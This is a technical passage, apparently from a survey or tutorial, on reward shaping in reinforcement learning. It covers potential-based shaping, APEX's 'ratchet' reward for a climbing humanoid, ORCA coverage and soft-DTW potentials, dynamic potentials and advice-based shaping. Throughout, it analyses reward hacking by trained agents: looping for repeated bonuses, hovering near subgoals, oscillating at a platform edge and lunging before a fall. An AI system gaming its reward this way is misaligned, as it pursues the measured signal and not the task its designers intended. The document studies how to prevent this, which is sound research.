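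For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0.2 for picking up a key, with a discount factor of 0.9. The door is already open, so the agent can reach the goal in two steps, for a return of 0.9. If it makes a detour to pick up the key at step 2 and reaches the goal at step 4, its return is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.729 = 0.909. The detour has the higher return, so the agent will fetch a key it doesn't need.

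If the designer treats the 0.2 as a potential, multiplies it by the discount factor when adding it to the reward, and subtracts it when the episode ends, the detour is worth 0.729 again. The bonus can then help the agent find the key when the agent needs it, without making the detour the better choice.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly is more dangerous. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, language models wrote reward functions for small grid puzzles with keys and doors, and excessive accumulated reward was one of the two most common faults. The functions could store information during an episode, such as whether the agent had already received the bonus for the key, so it was possible to give a bonus only once. The software ran a short training session and raised a warning if the average reward was above 0.5 while the agent succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. This check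 takes little computation and would also catch the looping agent in the standard example.

### A penalty for every step without a record

Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, reverse the sign. They trained a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms as high as 0.8 metres, which is more than the length of its legs. Their "ratchet" reward is

- 0 if the match is higher than at any earlier step
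- −1 otherwise

"Match" here means closeness to a goal state, because the robot has no demonstration to follow. For climbing up, the software tracks two measures, the height of the lower body and how far forward the centre of mass is. For each measure, it keeps a record and applies a penalty of 4 on every step that doesn't beat that record, until the robot reaches the goal.

In the standard example, the finisher sets a record at every step and has a return of 0. The hoverer and the looper set none after step 3, so both lose 1 at each of the remaining seventeen steps, for a return of −6.07. The finisher therefore leads them by 6.07, compared with only 0.18 under the reward for new records.

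The ratchet resembles an ordinary time penalty that the designer waives whenever the robot sets a new record. It isn't a difference of potentials, because the size of a gain doesn't matter. When the robot undoes its work, it receives only the usual penalty for a step without a record, but it keeps receiving that penalty until it passes its old best.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for this design. The agent gets feedback at every step, it can't gain reward by retreating and advancing again, and it has no reason to rush. Rushing is a problem because hard impacts can damage a robot. A reward for being close to the goal favours getting there fast, which works against the penalties for contact force. When the researchers trained with such a reward, the robot failed to succeed while keeping contact safe. When they cut the force penalties to a tenth, it reached the platform by jumping,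 which they considered too risky to try on a real robot.

The third reason has a weakness, because the rule penalizes a robot for holding still or retreating but not for creeping forward. A robot that rises one millimetre per step can go 350 steps without a height penalty and still be only 35 centimetres up. This can't go on for long when progress is a count of subgoals, but with a continuous measure the agent could avoid the penalty without ever reaching the goal. The robot does have another reason to get there, since it can earn the reward for correct posture in the last second of the episode only if it has reached the goal. Wang and colleagues report no creeping. In one recorded climb, the torso pauses at the edge while the robot places its leading leg, then moves on.

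A penalty at every step can also make ending the episode early attractive, as in the earlier example of the robot that throws itself to the floor. Here the robot earns 15 for every step it survives and loses 800 if it fails before time runs out. The two ratchet penalties add up to at most 8 per step, so they can't make falling worthwhile.

The record has to be in the state here too, but Wang and colleagues give it only to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards during training. The critic needs the record to predict the penalties. A second network chooses the actions without it, since the best action is probably much the same whether the robot is at its record or has slipped back. The finished robot doesn't use the critic, so it doesn't have to keep track of its record.

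In simulation, the robot climbed up in 98.8 per cent of 1,000 attempts. The real robot succeeded in 44 of 45 attempts, with platforms between 0.6 and 0.8 metres high and approach angles of up to 45 degrees.

### What the robot at the edge shows

The problem with the bicycle reward also appeared in the same experiments. For one comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the ratchet with a reward they call "Increment", which pays 4 whenever a measure is higher than at the previous step and nothing when it is lower. The robot went to the edge of the platform and moved back and forth there, retreating abruptly and then advancing slowly.

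The robot retreats quickly and then advances slowly because the rule rewards every step on which it improves, however small the improvement. This odd rhythm gives the highest share of rewarded steps.

Another reward produced the same behaviour even though it penalises moving away from the goal. It depends on the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction of the goal, so it is positive when the robot approaches and negative when it retreats, but speed hardly affects it. The penalty for one fast step back is about as large as the reward for one slow step forward, so the robot can take one fast step back, then several slow steps forward, and gain reward overall. A penalty for retreating therefore removes this gain only if it is proportional to the distance lost.

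Wang and colleagues describe Increment as rewarding the difference between the previous and the current distance to the goal, but their formula ignores losses. Increment's failure is therefore not evidence against rewarding gains minus losses, which would have penalized the robot for each retreat.

The comparison also changes two things at once. Increment compares the match with the previous step instead of the record, and it rewards improvement instead of penalizing its absence. Both rewards stop at the goal, so reaching it ends the positive rewards for a robot trained with Increment and the penalties for one trained with the ratchet.

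The standard example suggests this second difference matters a great deal. If the agent loses 1 at each step that is no better than the previous one, the looper's return is −3.26, the hoverer's is −6.07 and the finisher's is still 0. Finishing is best even without a record, but using the record makes the looper's return as low as the hoverer's, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to finish has no incentive to loop.

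### Two rules in one benchmark

Bushuyeu and colleagues use both gains minus losses and records, and explain why. For moving the ladder and handling the bulbs, the humanoid in *Fiatlux* gains or loses reward as this potential changes:

Φ = (d₀ − d)/d₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where d is the current distance to the target and d₀ is the distance at the start. (For removing the old bulb, which begins in its socket, Φ is instead its distance from the socket as a share of 10 centimetres.)

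Φ can't fall below 0, so a robot that moves further away than its starting point isn't penalized for the extra distance. This is harmless because it also gets no reward on the way back to the starting point. Gains and losses still cancel around a loop when the potential is limited, but not when the change is limited, as it was in the bicycle's reward.

For climbing the ladder, the reward depends on the record height of the robot's pelvis. Bushuyeu and colleagues reject this rule for the other stages because the robot could carry the old bulb almost to the disposal crate, drop it there and keep nearly all the credit. The concern is reasonable, but the example doesn't quite work because the robot would keep the same credit under either rule. If the bulb starts 4 metres from the crate and ends up on the floor 40 centimetres away, Φ = 0.9, which is worth 9 of the stage's 10 points. The robot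 keeps those points because dropping the bulb ends the episode and the last potential counts. The two rules differ only if the bulb moves away from the crate again.

If the robot drops the bulb, it loses a bonus of 5 for disposing of it and a bonus of 10 for completing the whole job, and it receives a smaller penalty for the drop. Setting the potential to 0 at every unsuccessful ending would also take back the 9 points.

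The bonuses in *Fiatlux* avoid the problem with the unneeded key because each one belongs to a stage that every successful run has to complete. A perfect run earns 30 points for progress and 25 in one-off bonuses. Before discounting, the bonuses add the same amount to every successful run, so they don't favor one successful route over another.

In the climbing task, the robot keeps its reward for height even if it falls, but a fall ends the episode and carries a separate penalty. The robot gets 500 per metre of new height and loses 200 for a fall, so the penalty cancels only 40 centimetres of climbing. A robot that lunges 60 centimetres upwards and falls scores 100 more than one that stays on the floor. Reaching the top scores far more, about 515 for height plus a bonus of 500, but an untrained robot will discover the lunge first. If the reward were gains minus losses, the fall would cancel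 the reward for the lunge.

The climbing reward also contains a small level reward. Keeping both hands and both feet on the ladder earns 0.25 per step, as much as half a millimetre of new height. Over a 6,000-step episode, this adds up to 1,500, which equals the reward for three metres of climbing if γ is 1, but only 5 centimetres if γ is 0.99. Rewarding only new records removes the reward for looping, but it can't prevent hovering if another part of the reward function rewards the robot for staying where it is.

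The robot's listed observations include its current height but not its record height. Two robots at the same height on the ladder can therefore earn different rewards for the same next step if one has been higher before.

Bushuyeu and colleagues report no robot trained with these rewards, so how much any of this affects learning is unknown. They tested a program that commands no movement, one that moves at random, and a ready-made robot model without further training, and none completed any stage. People controlling the robot remotely completed eight of the twelve stages, but not the four that involve climbing up or down the ladder.

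## Soft coverage used as a potential

Counting matched subgoals requires a yes-or-no decision about each one, but comparing a camera image with the demonstration only gives a distance to each frame. ORCA instead gives partial credit for near matches. It uses the current level of match as the reward, but a graded match can also serve as a potential.

The two potentials below are illustrative constructions. They combine published parts, but the original papers do not use those parts this way.

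### Averaging ORCA's coverage

ORCA's coverage C(t, j) estimates the probability that the agent has reached subgoals 1 to j in order by step t. The first potential is its average over all m subgoals:

Φ = (C(t, 1) + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, m)) / m

If every match is either 0 or 1, the average equals the record number of matched subgoals divided by m. The average is more useful than C(t, m) alone because C(t, m) stays close to 0 until the agent has matched nearly every subgoal.

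Suppose the hoverer in the standard example holds the third subgoal, and its match to the fourth is 0.135, the lowest possible value in Huey and colleagues' robot-arm experiments. Under ORCA's own reward, it receives 0.135 at every step. With averaged coverage as the potential, Φ is 3.135/4 = 0.784, and the hoverer receives −0.078 per step.

### The expected position under soft DTW

The second potential estimates how far along the demonstration the agent is. It builds on dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest pairing of two sequences by filling in a table. Let c(i, j) be the distance between frame i of the attempt and subgoal j, and let r(i, j) be the lowest total distance for aligning the first i frames with the first j subgoals. Then

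r(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of r(i−1, j−1), r(i−1, j) and r(i, j−1)

The three options correspond to advancing in both sequences, only in the attempt, or only in the demonstration.

Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, replace the smallest value with a soft minimum:

softmin(a₁, …, aₙ) = −τ · log(e^(−a₁/τ) + … + e^(−aₙ/τ))

The temperature τ controls how much values above the minimum count. For the values 1, 2 and 3, the soft minimum is 1.00 at τ = 0.1, 0.59 at τ = 1 and −9.02 at τ = 10. At τ = 0 it is defined as the ordinary minimum, which gives ordinary DTW.

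With this change, r(i, j) includes every valid alignment, weighted by e^(−cost/τ). An alignment that costs 1 more than another has about a seventh of its weight at τ = 0.5 and less than a twenty-thousandth at τ = 0.1.

The total cost would make a poor potential. *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series* (2020) shows that it can be negative and that, with squared distances, a sequence is never its own closest match. *Soft-MSM* (2026) describes a correction that subtracts half the cost of aligning each sequence with itself. Even with this correction, the cost measures how badly two whole sequences fit rather than how far the agent has progressed.

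The weights give a more direct answer. Cuturi and Blondel align complete sequences, so the last frame always goes with the last subgoal. For an unfinished attempt, the alignment has to be free to end at any subgoal j, with weight w(t, j) = e^(−r(t, j)/τ). The expected matched position is then

position = (1·w(t, 1) + 2·w(t, 2) + … + m·w(t, m)) / (w(t, 1) + … + w(t, m))

and the potential is this position divided by m, starting from 0 before the first step.

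Cuturi and Blondel wanted a differentiable measure so that they could train neural networks to output sequences. A reinforcement learning agent doesn't need to differentiate its reward, but the smoothing still helps. Suppose the best alignment ending at subgoal 2 costs 1.00, the best one ending at subgoal 4 costs 1.02, and a flicker in the image lowers the second cost to 0.98. With ordinary DTW, the position jumps from 2 to 4. If those two alignments were the only ones, the soft position at τ = 0.5 would move from 2.98 to 3.02.

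Too high a temperature rewards hovering. With distances of 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, the hoverer has a position of 3.01 at τ = 0.5 when it reaches the third subgoal. If it stays there, its position rises to 3.20 at the next step and eventually to 3.24, because each extra frame creates more alignments that end at the fourth subgoal. At τ = 0.1, its position stays at 3.00.

Unlike coverage, the expected position can fall. At τ = 0.1, if the agent slips from the third subgoal back to the second, the position is still 3 after one frame, because a real slip and a glitch in the latest frame have equal alignment costs. A second frame at the second subgoal breaks the tie in favor of a slip, and the position drops to 2.

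This potential also has a serious flaw because it measures where the attempt fits best, but not whether it fits well. An arm that waves about at a distance of 1 from all four subgoals has a position of 3.8 after 20 steps, which gives a potential of 0.95. The position is this high because most alignments spread the frames across the whole demonstration and end near its last subgoal, even though every ending gives the same total distance.

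Penalizing an alignment for each advance would reduce this effect. With a penalty of 0.5 at τ = 0.1, the waving arm's position is only 1.13. But the penalty would also make the position fall after a single bad frame, which would remove some of the protection against glitches.

### Potentials that depend on the history

Both potentials depend on everything the agent has seen in the episode, but the software doesn't have to store all the images. To update coverage, it needs only the m values of C(t−1, j) and the match between the new frame and each subgoal. To update the expected position, it needs only the m values of r(t−1, j) and the new distances. Cuturi and Blondel similarly point out that one can compute the soft DTW cost without storing the whole table.

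The designer can add these stored values to the state, as with the count of subgoals, and the original shaping theorem then applies. Bahrpeyma points out that if a potential has no such compact summary, the theorem has to be stated for histories.

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a version. Let h_t be the history up to step t. From that point on, the discounted shaping rewards are

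(γΦ(h_(t+1)) − Φ(h_t)) + γ(γΦ(h_(t+2)) − Φ(h_(t+1))) + …

Each later potential cancels as before, leaving −Φ(h_t). The agent can't change h_t with its next action, so for every action a

shaped value of a = unshaped value of a − Φ(h_t)

The best action is therefore the same with and without shaping. The proof assumes that the task never ends. If the task has episodes, the last potential in each episode must again be 0.

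Okudo and Yamada's own potential is a constant times the number of subgoals achieved. They asked people to name useful subgoals and tested the method on moving through four rooms, a pinball game and picking up an object. Agents learned faster with this potential than with the other methods tested, including a potential that was high only at the subgoals themselves. That alternative penalizes an agent for leaving each subgoal, even to go to the next one. These results support potentials that depend on history, but they don't specifically support graded ones.

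To reduce noise, Huey and colleagues' implementation of ORCA averages the distance between two frames over the next three frames of each sequence. This doesn't fit the proof, because if a potential used these distances, Φ(h_t) would depend on what the agent did after step t. The designer would have to average over the latest three frames instead.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) extends the history to cover the agent's whole training. It treats the learning algorithm as a policy that chooses actions based on everything it has experienced. An added reward preserves the best learning algorithm in every such problem if and only if it is a discounted difference of potentials over this longer history.

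The analysis also covers ordinary policies, which see only the current state, when the potential carries over from one episode to the next. A policy could then gain from raising the final potential of an episode. But if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, it can eventually hardly rise any further, and the policy that earns the most reward is close to the best one for the task. The proof requires all episodes to have the same length.

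Coverage doesn't need that result, because it resets each episode and the designer can set its last value to 0. The result would matter if the potential were the best coverage the agent had reached at any point in training.

Lidayan and colleagues tested a potential of this second kind in Mountain Car, where the car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. When they rewarded the car's current distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but didn't help the car learn, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. The car reached the goal sooner when the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance so far in training. Each condition had ten runs. This is encouraging for coverage, which is also unaffected by temporary setbacks, although the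 car had no demonstration to match.

### What the value estimate can see

As with the count of subgoals, hiding the coverage from the agent leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes learning harder. Khabibullaev and Dandekar state the guarantee about ranking explicitly for agents with no memory and a limited view. In their grid tasks, the potential kept its value when time ran out, which could change the difference between two policies' returns by at most about 0.08 for potentials between −1 and 0.

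The difficulty is with the value estimator, which predicts the return from the current situation and now has to predict the task return minus Φ. If its inputs are the same in two equally common situations, but coverage is 0.3 in one and 0.8 in the other, its prediction will be off by 0.25 each time.

Huey and colleagues gave their robot-arm agents the elapsed share of the episode as an input. This helps only to the extent that time predicts coverage, which it may do quite well late in training, when most attempts follow a similar course.

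With a potential, the designer can give the estimator Φ as an input. If the last potential is 0, all future shaping rewards add up to −Φ, so Φ is enough to account for the shaping. If the designer keeps the last potential, the estimator may need all m stored values, because they determine how later frames will change Φ.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that automatically subtracting Φ from the estimator's output would make the training errors exactly the same as without shaping, so the agent would get no help from the potential.

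In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, limited information may have caused training to fail. One task had a wall with a single opening, and the potential was based on the shortest path to the goal. When the agent could see a 7-by-7 area, all ten shaped runs learned the task. With a 5-by-5 area, three of the ten never did, and the agents moved in loops, while all ten unshaped runs succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the potential was giving a small reward for standing still, so they shifted it to penalize standing still instead, but two of ten runs still failed.

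They suggest that the estimator may have been unable to predict the shaping from the smaller view, or that the software's rescaling of rewards may have been responsible, but they tested neither explanation. In a similar task with lava instead of a wall, the same potential sped up learning with both views, so a limited view doesn't always cancel the benefit.

### Creeping closer and partial credit

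Partial credit rewards an agent for moving even slightly closer to a subgoal. Both potentials lie between 0 and 1, so plain differences in either one can add up to at most 1, no matter how many small steps the agent takes.

Because the formula includes γ, an agent that progresses too slowly also receives a negative reward. At γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.5, the next potential has to exceed 0.556 for the reward to be positive. An agent that raises its potential by only 0.01 receives −0.041, slightly better than the −0.05 for standing still.

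Ranking is a harder problem, because soft coverage can score an agent that fails the task above one that completes it. Suppose one agent matches all four subgoals at 0.9, and another matches three perfectly but the fourth only at 0.7. If a subgoal counts as done at a match of 0.8, only the first agent has completed the task. Yet its coverage is 0.9⁴ = 0.656, while the second agent's is 0.70.

With averaged coverage, the outcome depends on which subgoal the second agent misses, because an early miss lowers the coverage of every later subgoal.

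| Behaviour | Coverage of the whole demonstration | Averaged coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All four subgoals at 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.774 |
| First at 0.7, the rest at 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Second at 0.7, the rest at 1 | 0.700 | 0.775 |
| Third at 0.7, the rest at 1 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| Fourth at 0.7, the rest at 1 | 0.700 | 0.925 |

Averaging gives the right ranking if the agent misses the first subgoal, but not if it misses a later one. The error is largest for the last subgoal, where it probably matters most.

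Similarly, when Huey and colleagues trained on the ORCA reward from the start, the arm went for the bottle without the stick. They explain that an agent can either cover all subgoals about equally well, which often takes longer, or quickly cover most of them well and a few only partly. The second approach fails if a partly covered subgoal is essential, as grasping the stick was.

Changing ORCA's sensitivity λ can't correct the ranking by coverage of the whole demonstration. Multiplying the matches is equivalent to adding the distances, so this coverage is e^(−λ · total distance). In the example, λ = 1 and the total distance is 0.42 for the agent that completes the task and 0.36 for the one that doesn't. A different λ multiplies both exponents by the same factor, so the agent that doesn't complete the task still has the higher coverage.

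Squaring the distances would help because one large miss would then count for more than several small ones. The totals would become 0.04 and 0.13, which puts the agents in the right order. Setting a minimum standard for each subgoal would be more direct, but it would bring back the yes-or-no decision that partial credit was meant to avoid.

### When a wrong ranking is harmless

If the potential only supplements a task reward and its last value is 0, a wrong ranking can slow training but can't change which behaviour is best. An arm that pushes the bottle with its bare gripper still has a return of 0, however high its coverage.

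Müller and Kudenko tested how bad a potential can be before learning fails. They learned the potential from comparisons between pairs of images and deliberately reversed some or all of the correct answers. On a door-opening task, the agent still learned when every answer was wrong. Runs with mostly wrong answers tended to do worse at first than runs without shaping, but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made the agent explore more.

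Real errors had a similar effect. A small vision-language model compared images of doors and drawers opening no better than chance, but agents trained with its answers still did slightly better than agents trained without shaping. Adding the learned score directly to the task reward was riskier, helping in two of five tasks and hindering learning in the other three.

Without a task reward, the misranking becomes part of the objective. If the designer keeps the last potential and both agents stop after four steps, whole-demonstration coverage gives a return of 0.430 to the agent that completes the task and 0.459 to the agent that misses a subgoal. If skipping the grasp saves a step, the failing agent's return rises to 0.510, so more training would reinforce skipping it.

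Huey and colleagues have no separate task reward, so averaging ORCA's coverage alone would not make their setup safe. Judging success by a coverage threshold would have the same weakness as Robo-Dopamine's success reward, because any misranking near the threshold would affect what the agent learns.

### Noise in the distances

The distance between two images can change even when the robot doesn't move, and rewarding differences makes this noise larger relative to the reward. Suppose each reading of Φ has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. At γ = 0.9, the error in the shaping reward has a standard deviation of 0.067, while matching one more frame of a 100-frame demonstration raises the potential by only about 0.01. A level reward of 0.5 with the same error would be much easier to distinguish from the noise.

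Most of this noise cancels over an episode. If one reading is too high, the agent gets too much reward at that step and too little at the next, as long as the software uses the same reading in both differences. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, but the agent may need many more attempts to learn which actions helped.

Coverage keeps the highest match so far, so errors in the readings can raise it even when the arm makes no progress. Suppose a motionless arm has fully covered the first three of four subgoals, its true match to the fourth is 0.5, and each reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, its coverage of the fourth subgoal will rise to about 0.68 after 17 frames and about 0.76 after 125, because each frame gives it another chance of a high reading. Averaged over the four subgoals, this adds only 0.065 to the potential over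 125 frames, but the effect would be larger if many subgoals had noisy matches.

The simple threshold rule did better than ORCA at pushing a small cylinder to a target. Huey and colleagues attribute ORCA's poor results on this task to noisy distances. They also suspect that their image network is more sensitive to the robot arm than to fine details, so an attempt that misses a detail can still get good coverage.

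Huey and colleagues trained the network for the two-legged robot on about 9,000 images of different poses. When the robot fell over, the images no longer resembled those in the training set, and the network sometimes predicted that the robot was still upright and gave a high reward. To detect unfamiliar images, they trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the image features, and they reduced the reward when the reconstruction was poor.

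With a potential, the designer would have to apply this correction before calculating the difference. Suppose the expected position rises enough to add 0.3 to Φ while confidence is 1, then falls back while confidence is 0.2. If the software multiplies each difference by its confidence, the agent gains 0.3 and loses only 0.06, and it can repeat the loop to gain more. It would be safer to skip the doubtful frame and keep the m stored values from the previous step. The potential would then stay the same until the camera provided a reliable frame.

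## Alignments recomputed during an episode or during training

The potentials discussed so far follow fixed rules, so the same history always has the same potential. In practice, the score for a given moment can change. One more camera frame may show that the arm never had a proper grip on the stick, or a progress model that trains alongside the agent may score an old image differently after an update. Whether shaping stays neutral then depends on what the software does with the scores it has already used. It can

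- realign the attempt at every step but leave earlier potentials as they were
- realign the attempt and also re-score the previous step under the new alignment
- change the scoring rule itself between rounds of training

To distinguish these cases, let h_t be the history up to step t, and let the subscript of Φ indicate the alignment used. Φ_t(h_t) is the score the agent's situation received at step t, and Φ_(t+1)(h_t) is the score of that same situation under the alignment from step t+1.

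### Leaving earlier potentials as they were

In the safe version, the shaping reward for the step from t to t + 1 is

F = γΦ_(t+1)(h_(t+1)) − Φ_t(h_t)

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that rewards of this form leave the best policies unchanged, even if the potential never stops changing. The sum still telescopes because each step subtracts the same value of the potential that the previous step added, however it was computed.

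As with a fixed potential, the last potential of an episode normally has to be 0, the potentials in an endless task have to stay within fixed limits, and the state has to include whatever the potentials depend on. Bahrpeyma adds that the task reward and the environment's response to actions must not change, and that the software must be able to calculate each potential when needed, without using later frames.

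The theorem doesn't cover bonuses that change over time in some other way, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out.

Suppose that in the standard example the alignment at step 3 puts the agent at the third subgoal, with a potential of 0.75. The frame at step 4 then shows that the grip had failed and the agent is still at the second. The reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.3, the same as for losing a subgoal the agent had really matched. This reward takes back the excess reward given at step 3.

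Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that carried no useful information. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, losing 1 per step and earning 100 at the goal. Whenever it entered a cell, the software picked a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the upper limit was the cell's distance from the goal, so the potentials tended to draw the agent away from it. Over 100 repeats of 1,000 episodes, the agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than without shaping. This contradicts some researchers' assumption that an agent can't settle on a policy until its rewards settle.

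Using a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing starting value estimates, but using a changing one is not, because starting estimates can't include later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that a learner with a changing potential and one with only starting estimates can begin to differ as soon as the agent reaches a state whose potential has changed. For a single agent, the difference affects only exploration if the agent trains long enough under the usual conditions for convergence.

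### Re-scoring the previous step

Software that realigns the whole attempt at each step gets a fresh score for every earlier frame as well. It may seem tidier to take both potentials from the newest alignment:

F = γΦ_(t+1)(h_(t+1)) − Φ_(t+1)(h_t)

In the failed-grip example, the reward at step 4 is now 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the agent has kept the reward for a subgoal it never matched.

To see what this does to the return, add and subtract Φ_t(h_t) at every step. The reward splits into the safe version plus a remainder:

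F = [γΦ_(t+1)(h_(t+1)) − Φ_t(h_t)] + [Φ_t(h_t) − Φ_(t+1)(h_t)]

The first bracket telescopes. The second does not, and over an episode it leaves

Σ γ^t [Φ_t(h_t) − Φ_(t+1)(h_t)]

This sum adds to the agent's reward when a new alignment lowers the estimate of its past progress, and subtracts from it when a new alignment raises that estimate. If the errors go both ways equally often and the agent can't influence their direction, the sum is only noise. Otherwise it becomes part of what the agent is trained to maximise.

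Suppose a hoverer always stands at 3/4, but the software re-scores its previous standing to 2/4 at every step. It then receives 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.175 per step instead of −0.075. This is the same reward it earned when it first matched the third subgoal, and it now earns it at every step without moving.

With a success reward of 1 and a last potential of 0, the hoverer's return over 20 steps rises from 0 to 1.52. If the software never re-scores the finisher's past, the finisher still gets 0.729, so the success reward would have to exceed 2.08 for finishing to give the higher return. Without a time limit, the success reward would have to exceed 2.5 at γ = 0.9 and 25 at γ = 0.99. Keeping the potentials between 0 and 1 doesn't keep the hoverer's gain small, because the agent can collect the difference at every step.

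### Why whole-episode alignments invite this

Dynamic time warping and optimal transport are designed for complete sequences. They match all frames at once, and adding a frame can change how earlier ones are matched.

Suppose a designer runs ordinary DTW on the frames so far and scores the agent's progress at each frame by the furthest subgoal paired with that frame. If the agent hovers at the third of four subgoals, DTW still has to pair the newest frame with the last subgoal, so that frame scores 4/4. One step later, DTW pairs the same frame with the third subgoal, which it fits perfectly, and its score drops to 3/4. The frame that is now newest scores 4/4, so the agent's reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.75 = +0.15 at every step. If the software had kept the earlier frame's original score of 1, the reward would have been −0.1.

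Optimal transport reassigns frames because it gives every subgoal an equal share of them. After four steps, the hoverer has two frames at the third subgoal, and one of them must be matched to the fourth. After eight steps, it has six such frames, but each subgoal must now get two, so two of the six identical frames are matched to the first and second subgoals. The assignments of earlier frames have changed, although the images have not.

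An alignment that detects lost progress, but late, can also let the agent gain reward by looping. Soft DTW with a free end and a low temperature took two frames to register a slip from the third subgoal to the second. Suppose the agent slips, stays at the second subgoal for two frames and then regains the third, and the software corrects its alignment of the first of those frames only when it processes the second frame.

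| Step in the loop | Old score kept | Previous step re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, not yet noticed | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Slip noticed | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| Third subgoal regained | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| Discounted total | −0.203 | +0.022 |

Re-scoring removes the penalty for the loss but keeps the reward for the recovery. Without a time limit, finishing at once earns a higher return than repeating this loop only if the success reward exceeds 0.83 at γ = 0.9, or 8.3 at γ = 0.99.

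A designer can also wait until the episode is over, align it once, and use that alignment for every step. The shaping rewards then telescope to −Φ(h₀) plus the usual last term. But the potential of an early frame depends on what the agent did afterwards, which breaks the condition that potentials not depend on later frames. This can mislead a learner that judges an action only by the rewards that follow it.

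Suppose actions A and B are equally good for the task, but the movements after B cause the final alignment to move the agent's current frame from 3/4 to 2/4. From this point on, shaping adds −0.75 after A and −0.5 after B, so B looks better by 0.25. Shaping also adds 0.25 less on the step before the choice if the agent picks B. This cancels B's advantage over the whole episode, but not in the return counted from the choice onward.

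The software can realign as often as needed if it stores the last potential it used and subtracts that stored value at the next step. This is easy with ORCA's coverage and with the expected position under soft DTW with a free end, because the values stored for one frame don't change when later frames arrive.

### Replaying old steps under a new potential

Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the agent learns repeatedly. If the potential changes between training rounds, the stored rewards are out of date. Suppose the old model gave an image of the third subgoal a potential of 0.6 and the revised model gives it 0.75. For a stored step in which the agent stays at that subgoal, the software could calculate the reward in three ways.

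| Potentials used | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Old one at both ends | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 | −0.06 |
| New one at both ends | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 | −0.075 |
| Old one before the step, new one after it | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.6 | +0.075 |

The mixed version looks like Devlin and Kudenko's formula, which also uses an older potential before the step and a newer one after it. In a live episode, a reward of +0.075 would be harmless because the revision happens once and the next step subtracts 0.75. In the buffer, every stored step of hovering gets +0.075, and the step after it subtracts only 0.6. Bahrpeyma concludes that the telescoping argument fails for such a sequence. The leftover term rewards the agent for being in any state whose potential has risen since the software stored the step.

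Relabelling both ends of each transition with the new potential is sound in a narrower sense. Each relabelled buffer describes a task shaped by one fixed potential, so the original theorem applies and the shaping doesn't change the best policies. After each revision of the potential, the agent faces a new shaped task with the same best policies but different values. Bahrpeyma describes this as a sequence of distinct problems and points out that neither theorem shows that the agent will learn to solve them.

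Changing a potential makes the existing value estimates wrong. When the potential of the third subgoal rises from 0.6 to 0.75, the estimate for every action there should fall by 0.15, but each estimate falls only as the agent trains on that action again. Until then, the action is overvalued by up to 0.15. Leaving the old rewards in the buffer avoids sudden changes, but the estimates then mix several versions of the potential for as long as the old steps remain. Either problem should fade if the revisions become small or stop some time before training ends.

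Bahrpeyma also warns about potentials that depend on the learner, for example on its value estimates or the contents of its buffer. One can prove invariance for a larger process that combines the learner and its environment, but this doesn't establish invariance for the original task.

### When the potential depends on the action

Dynamic potential-based advice, an earlier method, was meant to make any advice safe by converting it into a changing potential. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a mistake in its proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

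The method starts with a reward that expresses the advice, such as 1 whenever the agent takes a recommended action. It then looks for a potential Φ(s, a), defined for each state s and action a, whose discounted change from one step to the next equals that reward. It learns this potential during training, the same way the agent learns its value estimates, and uses the discounted changes as shaping rewards.

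By telescoping, shaping lowers the value of each action by its potential. The original proof used the potential from the start of training, which was 0 for every action, so the ranking of actions seemed safe. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the right quantity is the current potential:

shaped value of a = unshaped value of a − Φ_t(s, a)

A potential that depends only on the state or the history lowers the values of all actions equally. This one lowers them by different amounts, so it can change which action ranks highest. More directly, once the method has learned its target potential, the shaping reward equals the advice, and the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice. Applying the method to a level reward would therefore bring hovering back.

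Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, a γ of 0.3 and advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. An agent next to the goal can step away and come back repeatedly, collecting 1 from the advice every two steps. The discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, whereas entering the goal gives 1. In training, the agent did not converge to the best policy, even with much more exploration. The method's first tests had used only helpful advice, so they had not revealed the fault.

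Under the corrected rule, the agent chooses the action with the highest sum of shaped value and Φ_t(s, a). Agents that used this rule learned the best policy despite the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents that received no advice. This method gives rewarded actions increasingly negative potentials, so the latest potential, which the agent adds when choosing an action, is lower than the potentials that shaped its value estimates. The correction therefore makes the agent less likely to choose the recommended actions.

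Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its ordinary value estimates Q and the advice potential Φ separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξ · Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the best policy with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice. But in the small grid, the best settings removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. Behboudian and colleagues chose these numbers by trying several, but a designer would usually have to choose before knowing how good the advice is.

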